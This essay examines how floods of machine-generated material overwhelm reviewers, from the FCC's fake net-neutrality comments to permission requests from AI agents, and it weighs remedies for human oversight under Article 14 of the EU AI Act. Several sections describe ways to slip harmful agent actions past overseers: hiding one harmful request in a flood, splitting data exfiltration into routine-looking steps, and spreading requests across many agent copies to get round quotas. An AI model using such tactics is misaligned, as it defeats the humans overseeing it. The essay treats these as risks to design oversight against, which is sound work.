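The additional complaints therefore seem to have led to far fewer inquiries than the earlier ones. One explanation is that chatbots send people to the Ombudsman with problems outside its mandate, and the office has set up an AI taskforce to reduce such complaints. But a team of about 75 people may also have had no time to open more inquiries, however good the complaints were. The figures can't separate these explanations, and some inquiries don't begin with a complaint. Even so, the office opened 79 more inquiries, a benefit it would have lost by turning away the extra complaints.

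According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, said that changes to internal procedures can help only to a limited extent. Her office has contacted the EU's anti-fraud office and its data protection supervisor about the effects of generative AI. Such cooperation could help more than faster reading, because a complaint that goes to the right office from the start needs only one review. Chatbot companies could also help by correcting their chatbots' answers about the Ombudsman's mandate.

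Congress receives far more messages. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, or about 415 per member per day. Committees have roughly 40 percent fewer staff than in 1980. As with the drafting office, the shortage of reviewers began before generative AI.

### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person about 183 years of full-time work.

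After investigating for several years, the New York Attorney General concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the public comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. About 8.5 million of these came from a campaign, funded by broadband companies, to repeal the net neutrality rules. The campaign had paid marketing firms to recruit real people, but most of the firms made up the responses or reused names they already had. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments for net neutrality under invented names.

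Jeff Kao, a data scientist, had found some of the fakes within months by grouping comments with similar wording. His *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017) describes about 1.3 million comments that came from a single template, with synonyms swapped in at fixed places in each sentence. Calderoli had described much the same substitution method two years earlier.

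The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. It said it had not relied on comments without substance, and the flood probably had little effect on its legal reasoning. The flood still harmed the people whose names the firms had used without permission, and nobody could use the totals to tell what the public thought.

### An argument counts once

The FCC could adopt a rule without answering 22 million comments separately because public comment is not a vote. An agency has to address the relevant arguments and facts, and repeating an argument does not make it stronger. If a million people send the same objection, one good answer is enough. The amount of work therefore depends on how many different points people make, which copying does not increase.

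This rule suits comments better than amendments. An agency can answer a point in one paragraph and leave every copy on file, whereas a parliament that treats amendments alike has to decide what happens to each of them, with the risks seen in the Italian kangaroo. The rule also works fairly well when comments are paraphrased. If staff fail to notice that two comments make the same argument, they read it twice, but the agency does not owe it a second answer.

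In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued advice titled *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. The three categories in the title call for different treatment. A mass campaign may consist of sincere people who signed a form letter, and a computer-generated comment may contain a good argument. Only a falsely attributed comment, which carries the name of someone who never sent it, is deceptive by definition.

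The Conference recommended that agencies consider using software to find duplicates and publishing one example of a set of identical comments rather than all of them. It also suggested letting people have a comment removed or made anonymous if somebody else had submitted it in their name. These measures are sensible, and the first two also make the file easier for the public to read. The advice doesn't include measurements of how much time they save.

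Counting each argument once creates a search problem, because the most valuable comment may be one that only a single person sent. Suppose that staff read a random sample of 5,000 out of 22 million comments. An argument that appears in one comment in every thousand will almost certainly turn up:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

An argument that appears in only one of 22 million comments has about a 0.02 percent chance of being included in a sample of 5,000. A sample is therefore a good way to learn what the campaigns are saying, but it will almost certainly miss a lone engineer who has noticed a technical mistake. To find the engineer's letter, an agency needs software that removes near-copies and leaves the unusual comments for people to read. The software must not discard the letter because it begins with a paragraph from a campaign.

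The number of comments can also matter. If 10,000 farmers each write that a regulation would close their farm, that number is evidence of the regulation's effects, even if they all use the same form letter. Fake names make such counts unreliable, so an agency needs to verify who sent the comments if it plans to use the numbers as well as the arguments.

### Making authors explain their papers

Academic reviewers can't use this rule, because each paper is supposed to make a new claim. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 conference. Its program committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An expert can take days to check a long proof, and a wrong proof may take the longest because the error could be anywhere.

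Authors may submit at most five papers. The conference publishes the list of submissions with the authors' names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The three requirements affect different people. The cap restrains a few very productive authors, but 333 people submitting five papers each could still produce 1,665 submissions. The public list makes a careless submission embarrassing, which matters more to someone with a reputation in the field. The video takes every author some time for each paper, and it tests what the committee was worried about. Someone could read out a chatbot-written script, so the test isn't very strict, although an expert may well notice when a speaker doesn't understand the words.

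In November 2026 the public list contained 1,665 submissions, about twice the roughly 800 that earlier editions had drawn. The rules did not keep submissions at their old level, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them, so they may have prevented a larger increase. The count also does not measure quality. If most of the additional papers are correct and their authors understand them, the conference is short of reviewers rather than flooded.

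### Requests from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents have also become reviewers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of these requests.

People often cite such a figure as proof that users click "yes" without reading. It can't prove that, because most of the requests may be harmless. Imagine 1,000 requests, of which ten would do damage, and two users who each approve 930:

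| | Harmless, approved | Harmless, refused | Harmful, approved | Harmful, refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inattentive user | 921 | 69 | 9 | 1 |
| Careful user | 930 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

Both users approve 93 percent of requests. The first refuses requests more or less at random and stops one harmful action in ten. The second stops every harmful action and also refuses 60 harmless ones, perhaps because they were not what the user wanted. To tell these users apart, somebody has to know which requests were harmful.

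Still, reviewers' attention is likely to suffer when nearly everything they see is harmless. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for a particular kind of object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

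At those rates, someone who reviews 20 items, ten of them bad, would miss fewer than one bad item on average. If 980 harmless items were added, the reviewer would miss about three of the same ten, even though they would be no harder to recognise. The exact rates won't carry over from searching pictures to reading commands, but the Cafon Court error in Toronto fits the pattern, since the members had been rejecting nearly everything for days.

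A user who approves an agent's actions also has a reason to hurry that the lawyers and clerks did not have. The agent stops until the user answers, so refusing or reading carefully delays work the user wants done.

Anthropic's response was an "auto mode", in which a second AI model screens the agent's actions so that the user has fewer requests to answer. If the screening is accurate, the remaining requests should contain a higher share of harmful ones, and Wolfe's results suggest that this would make the harmful ones easier to catch. But the user never sees the actions that the screening model lets through, so no human reviews any harmful ones among them.

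## Which lessons carry over to people who oversee AI systems

Someone who oversees AI agents can have more requests waiting than anyone could read, much as Pietro Grasso had more amendments in 2015. It is tempting to conclude that overseers should do what parliaments did. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers have a fixed number of hours.
2. Software can produce another item at almost no cost.
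3. Reviewers can recognise a flood.
4. They know who sent it and can limit that sender.
5. Ignoring an item does no harm.
6. Methods that protect parliaments under these conditions, such as refusal, quotas and grouping, will therefore protect overseers too.

Overseers of AI systems clearly have the same problem as parliaments, because their hours for review are fixed and machines can produce output with little effort. The parliamentary methods work because of premises 3 to 5, which hold much less reliably for AI systems. In particular, ignoring something an AI system does can be very harmful.

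Hardly anyone has directly tested whether the lessons of amendment flooding apply to overseeing AI. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The case for and against applying these lessons therefore rests largely on reasoning and on evidence from other kinds of review.

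### How load becomes a backlog

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit on human review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

The load on reviewers is V × L, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period and L is the time a proper review of one item takes. C is the time reviewers have. A team with 500 minutes a day for one-minute reviews can handle 500 items. If 600 arrive, the team must read faster or leave some for later.

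Reading faster is probably more dangerous, because it is hard to notice from outside. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who can get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. When that happens, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Time pressure seems to make reviewers approve more, at least in patent offices.

A backlog is easier to see. With 600 arrivals and 500 reviews a day it grows by 100 a day, so it reaches 10,000 after 100 days. Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the wait:

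waiting time = backlog ÷ items reviewed per day = 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 days

The premise that reviewers' hours are fixed is too strong, since an organisation can hire more people. Naito replies that hiring adds capacity at a roughly steady rate, while machine-written output can grow by a percentage every year. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by

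ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Halving the growth rate to 15 percent would nearly double the time left. Naito has not calibrated the inequality with data from any institution, but the arithmetic holds for any load that grows at a steady percentage rate.

Companies that run their own AI agents have an advantage over parliaments because they decide how many agents to run, while a chamber cannot tell its members to stop writing amendments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, suggests setting a threshold for reviewers' capacity, beyond which the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Naito's argument is mainly about institutions that anyone may send work to, such as patent offices and courts. Naito accepts that a hospital whose doctors use AI for diagnosis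 may keep up, because it controls its caseload.

### Cheap items that take a long time to read

Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Naito reports that the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. The premise that machine output takes little effort to produce seems sound for text and computer commands, but less so for work that needs a laboratory or a clinical trial.

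If overseers limit only the number of items, senders can still increase the load by making each item longer. Naito expects applicants who use AI to respond to a limit on patent applications by adding claims, pages and references. Similarly, a coding agent that may file only 20 requests a day could put 5,000 changed lines of code into each. Reading one day's requests at one second a line would take almost 28 hours.

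Patent offices already charge more for larger applications. The European Patent Office, for example, adds a fee for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. Someone overseeing an AI system could likewise limit how many lines it changes or files it touches. Naito favours such counts because nobody has to judge the content. Judging it would take up a reviewer's time or depend on an AI system that might be wrong. The counts are crude, though, because a single line of code can delete a database.

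### Floods that nobody recognises

Roberto Calderoli told reporters about his program before he used it to generate 82 million amendments. Someone overseeing an AI system may get no such warning, and a language model can word every item differently. But the actions of AI agents are sometimes easier to compare than texts. A computer can record which files a command changes, so an overseer can group requests by what they do, even if the agent describes each one differently.

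Grouping requests by effect can still miss harm that comes from several requests combined. One request might copy customer records to a temporary folder, another might compress the folder, and a later one might send a file to an outside server. Each looks routine and would probably go into a different group. Amendments can interact too, but members vote on the whole bill at the end, whereas a reviewer might never see all of an agent's actions together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise an agent while it works.

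A flood sent to an overseer may also have a different aim. Calderoli's batch was effective because of its size, and hardly any single amendment in it mattered. Someone who wants to get a harmful change past an overseer needs only one item to go through, and the others help hide it. That person has good reason to keep the volume just below the level at which anyone would call it a flood.

Most overloaded queues probably have nobody flooding them on purpose, because agents produce many requests in the course of their work. A harmful request among them may be an honest mistake by the system or its user, but an exhausted reviewer is just as likely to miss it as a deliberate one.

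### One sender with a thousand accounts

An AI system can run as 1,000 copies, each with its own account, so nobody has to fake an identity to get around a per-account quota.

Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistakes. An overseer who finds an error in one copy's work can therefore look for it in the others. But if 1,000 copies report that a change is safe, their reports may be little better evidence than a single report. Agreement among 1,000 legislators would be much better evidence, because they have different interests and information.

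Whether anyone can limit the real sender depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can count every copy of an agent against the quota of the team that started it. Organisations that share an environment would have to agree on whose quota each copy counts against. On the open internet, a reviewer often cannot distinguish 1,000 customers from one customer with 1,000 agents.

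### What happens to an item that nobody reviews

Rejecting an amendment leaves the bill unchanged. Grasso could refuse 72 million amendments unread because the worst likely result was the loss of a good idea, which its author could propose again in a later bill. Approving them unread would have been far more dangerous, because one bad amendment could have damaged the constitution even if millions of others were harmless.

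Rejecting in bulk is therefore fairly safe, and approving in bulk isn't. Overseers of AI systems often have to deal with queues in which doing nothing amounts to approval:

| Item | If nobody reviews it | What a flood does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment to a bill | The bill stays the same | Delays the bill |
| Agent's request for permission | The agent waits | Stops useful work |
| Action that goes ahead unless someone objects within a day | The action takes effect | Lets harmful actions through |
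| Alert about a possible fault | The fault continues | Hides the real alert |

Suppose that an overseer can review 500 actions a day and that unreviewed actions take effect in the evening. If 500 arrive, one of them harmful, the overseer will read the harmful one, though perhaps not recognise it. If the sender adds 99,500 harmless actions and the overseer reads 500 at random, the chance of reading the harmful one is

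500 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5%

This rule rewards flooding because it lets unreviewed actions take effect. Adding harmless items raises the chance from zero to 99.5 percent that the harmful action takes effect unread. If unreviewed actions stayed blocked, the same flood would only cause delay.

The default also changes the effect of refusing to review. Refusing to examine an amendment in the Italian Senate kept it out of the bill, but an overseer who refuses to examine a batch approves it if the queue lets unreviewed items through.

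Blocking has risks too. An agent might ask to install an urgent security fix, or a chemical plant's control system might ask to close a valve on an overheating tank. Unlike a bill, the plant can change while the request waits. Overseers should decide whether to block or allow each kind of action by default, according to which mistake would be worse.

### One queue under each remedy

Suppose 100,000 requests from 20 senders are waiting, and the overseer can still review 500 a day. Each request stays blocked until the overseer reviews it. Nineteen of the senders have sent 50 ordinary requests each, 950 in total, and the twentieth has sent the other 99,050.

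| Method | Reviews needed | Time | Ordinary requests eligible for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read everything | 100,000 | 200 days | 950 |
| Refuse the whole queue | 0 | None | 0 |
| Quota of 20 per sender | 400 | Less than a day | 380 |
| Same quota, 1,000 false senders added | 20,400 | About 41 days | 380 |
| Make 300 groups and read one item from each | 300 | Less than a day | Depends on the groups |
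| Make 300 groups and read 50 from each | Up to 15,000 | Up to 30 days | Depends on the groups |

Refusing the whole queue punishes nineteen senders for what one did. The overseer could instead refuse only that sender's large batch and finish the other 950 requests in two days, but would lose any useful work in the batch.

The quota brings the load to 100 reviews below a day's capacity. It also removes 570 requests from the nineteen senders who did nothing unusual. If the twentieth sender opens 1,000 more accounts and spreads the batch across them, the quota admits 20,400 requests. If reviewers then take requests in random order, only about nine of each day's 500 reviews would go to the other nineteen senders.

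Reading one request from a group gives a rough idea of what the group is about, but it is a poor basis for approving the rest. With 300 groups averaging 333 requests each, a reviewer who did this would read only 300 requests and approve an average of 332 others per group unread.

### Taking turns

Computer networks can limit a heavy sender without discarding anything. A gateway is a machine that passes data between networks. If it forwards data in order of arrival, the fastest sender gets most of the gateway's capacity. In *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) built on an earlier suggestion by Nagle and proposed fair queueing, in which the gateway keeps a separate queue for each conversation and serves the queues in turn. A sender that floods the gateway mostly makes its own queue longer.

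In the worked example, each of the 20 senders would get 25 reviews a day, and the nineteen ordinary senders would be finished in two days. The overseer could then spend all 500 daily reviews on the twentieth sender's remaining 99,000 requests, which would take another 198 days. If the overseer reviewed requests in order of arrival instead, the ordinary ones might wait behind the flood for all that time.

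Fair queueing is better than the quota here because all 950 ordinary requests get a review. It is just as vulnerable to false accounts, though. With 1,020 senders taking turns, the ordinary senders would need 50 rounds of 1,020 reviews each:

50 × 1,020 ÷ 500 = 102 days

A network gateway that counts only packets would favour senders with large packets, so fair queueing measures the amount of data instead. Overseers should likewise divide review time among senders rather than allot each a number of items, because a single request could take all day to read.

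Fair queueing also doesn't fix a bad default. It keeps a flood from crowding out the other senders, but unreviewed requests in the flood can still take effect. If they did so each evening, the overseer would read 25 of the twentieth sender's requests and let 99,025 through.

### Random samples within a group

An overseer who cannot read a whole group can read part of it at random. Suppose that a group contains 1,000 requests and the overseer reads 50. If one request is harmful, the chance of finding it is

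50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

If 50 requests are harmful, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

As with the net neutrality comments, sampling is a much better way to find what is common than what is rare. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single harmful request among the 1,000, the overseer would have to read 950 of them. Reading 50 requests and finding none harmful still leaves a lot of doubt, because that would happen about 5 percent of the time even if 58 of the 1,000 were harmful.

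This matters much less for rejection. A useful request in a group of near-copies also has only a 5 percent chance of turning up in the sample, but its sender can submit it again if the overseer rejects the group. After a mistaken approval, it may be impossible to recover the deleted files or the money.

When requests differ in only one place, software can help the overseer check all of them. For example, 1,000 requests to delete files might differ only in the file name. At two seconds each, the overseer could read a list of the names in about half an hour and notice the one that belongs to the customer database. This is the Toronto method of reading out only the street names, and it works only if a computer has confirmed that the requests are otherwise identical.

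Approving a rule works even better than approving a group. The overseer could allow an agent to delete files more than 30 days old from one temporary folder, and ordinary software could check every request against that rule. A request to delete the customer database would then stay blocked, however many harmless requests surrounded it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes such bounded permissions among the safeguards that can support human control without manual review of every action. The overseer still has to think of the worst thing the rule would allow, and may overlook something, such as an important file left in the temporary folder.

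### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively" while they are in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces.

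*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just a person who is present. It also cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure doesn't show whether the clinicians did better or worse with AI overall, but it suggests that reviewers can defer to a machine even when they aren't flooded with material.

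*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to intervene, but not to take part in each decision. A company may therefore let outputs take effect without review, and a flood is most dangerous under that default.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context, but it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Suppose someone can stop any of 100,000 decisions a day but has time to look at only 500. Under the better reading of the article, this oversight is probably not effective, even if the person has every power the article lists, because the power to override a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome.

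*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether oversight that only reacts to an agent's actions can be effective enough under Article 14. If it can't, companies that build agents would also have to design them so that overseers can anticipate what they will do. An overseer could, for example, approve a plan before the agent starts. A plan with 200 steps would then need one decision instead of 200, although the overseer would need a way to notice if the agent departed from it.

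When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the law blocks any action on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A team that can do 500 reviews a day could confirm only 250 identifications, so a flood of matches would cause delay instead of wrongful action. EU or national law can make a large exception, lifting the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if it considers two checks disproportionate.

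None of this is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU signed on 8 July 2026, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. For those products, the Commission may limit some requirements, including Article 14, if other EU law protects people at least as well.

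Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management. The one on human oversight was still a draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the draft's public consultation. A standard would be a good place for a workload rule, such as a duty to state how many items each overseer can properly review.

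Organisations can start measuring this now. In a checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) suggests tracking how often overseers detect errors and how often they override the system. The override rate is as hard to interpret as a user's approval rate. Error detection is more informative, and Naito and Reid et al. both suggest measuring it by planting errors. If an overseer finds 18 of 20 planted errors when reviewing 200 items a day but only nine when reviewing 500, 500 is too many.

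### Blocked work

Blocking unreviewed items by default would make many AI agents nearly useless. People use agents to get work done while they do something else, and a queue of 100,000 requests would stop that work for 200 days. Frequent requests also make reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes human attention as a finite resource that an agent's safety system uses up each time it asks a person to decide.

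This is a good argument against asking a person about everything, but it doesn't justify letting through whatever a person isn't asked about. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes letting routine work go ahead within preset limits and having people review cases where their judgment affects safety or usefulness. Reid and colleagues would similarly leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules.

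If the rules settled 95 percent of the 100,000 requests, reviewing the remaining 5,000 would take ten days. To cut that to one day, the rules would have to settle 99.5 percent. An organisation that can't write rules to settle that many requests without allowing serious harm should run fewer agents or accept the delay.

### Ignored warnings

A power to set aside a flood of messages unread can become a way to ignore bad news. Suppose a monitoring program sends 3,000 alerts about an AI system in the week before the system's launch. A manager who wants to keep the launch date could call the alerts a flood and refuse them. Grasso's critics similarly worried about a presiding officer who could decide alone that there were too many amendments.

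The manager might be right, because a faulty sensor can easily produce 3,000 false alarms. If the staff had no power to refuse alerts, they would probably skim them or stop looking. Naito argues that an overloaded institution rations its attention in any case, either openly under stated rules or silently through delay and careless reading. Open rationing is better because other people can check it.

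Some safeguards would make the power harder to abuse. The organisation could write the test for a flood in advance, as Canada's House of Commons did, keep every item an overseer refuses, and have someone outside the project read a random sample. More importantly, too many alerts should pause the system they concern. The manager in the example would then gain nothing by ignoring them, since the launch would have to wait until somebody had found what caused the alerts.

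An automatic pause lets anyone who can send false alerts stop the system. That risk may be acceptable for an experimental agent with access to customer accounts. But an automatic pause would be a bad rule for software that runs a hospital's ventilators, because the ventilators would need a safe way to keep working while people investigate.

### AI reviewers

The shortage of attention may be temporary, which could overturn the analogy altogether. An AI reviewer, which parliaments never had, can read 100,000 requests without getting tired. If AI can review requests as fast as AI can write them, the load may no longer exceed the capacity to review it.

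Naito replies that somebody would have to verify the AI reviewer, and that a person who approves its results without doing so is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. This is right about accountability but underestimates how useful an imperfect reviewer can be. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 requests are harmful. An AI reviewer flags 99 of those, and also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,900 harmless requests:

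99 + 999 = 1,098 requests for a person to read

A person could read them in a little over two days instead of 200, and the AI reviewer would miss only one harmful request. No parliamentary method in the worked example performs nearly as well.

The calculation assumes that the AI reviewer catches 99 percent of harmful requests, which is hard to confirm. The reviewer has passed 98,902 requests, and a person who read 500 of those at random would have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding the harmful one. A better test is to plant harmful requests. If the reviewer flags 297 out of 300, the 99 percent figure is believable for harms like those, but it may still be too high for a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant. If the reviewer and the agent use the same model, the reviewer may also miss the mistakes that the agent tends to make.

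AI reviewers are therefore a strong reason to revise the premise that review capacity is fixed, and they are likely to improve. The overseer would then mostly test the AI reviewer, read what it flags and decide what happens when its result is uncertain, rather than read requests. Article 14 would still require that people be able to override and stop a high-risk system, however good the AI reviewer was.
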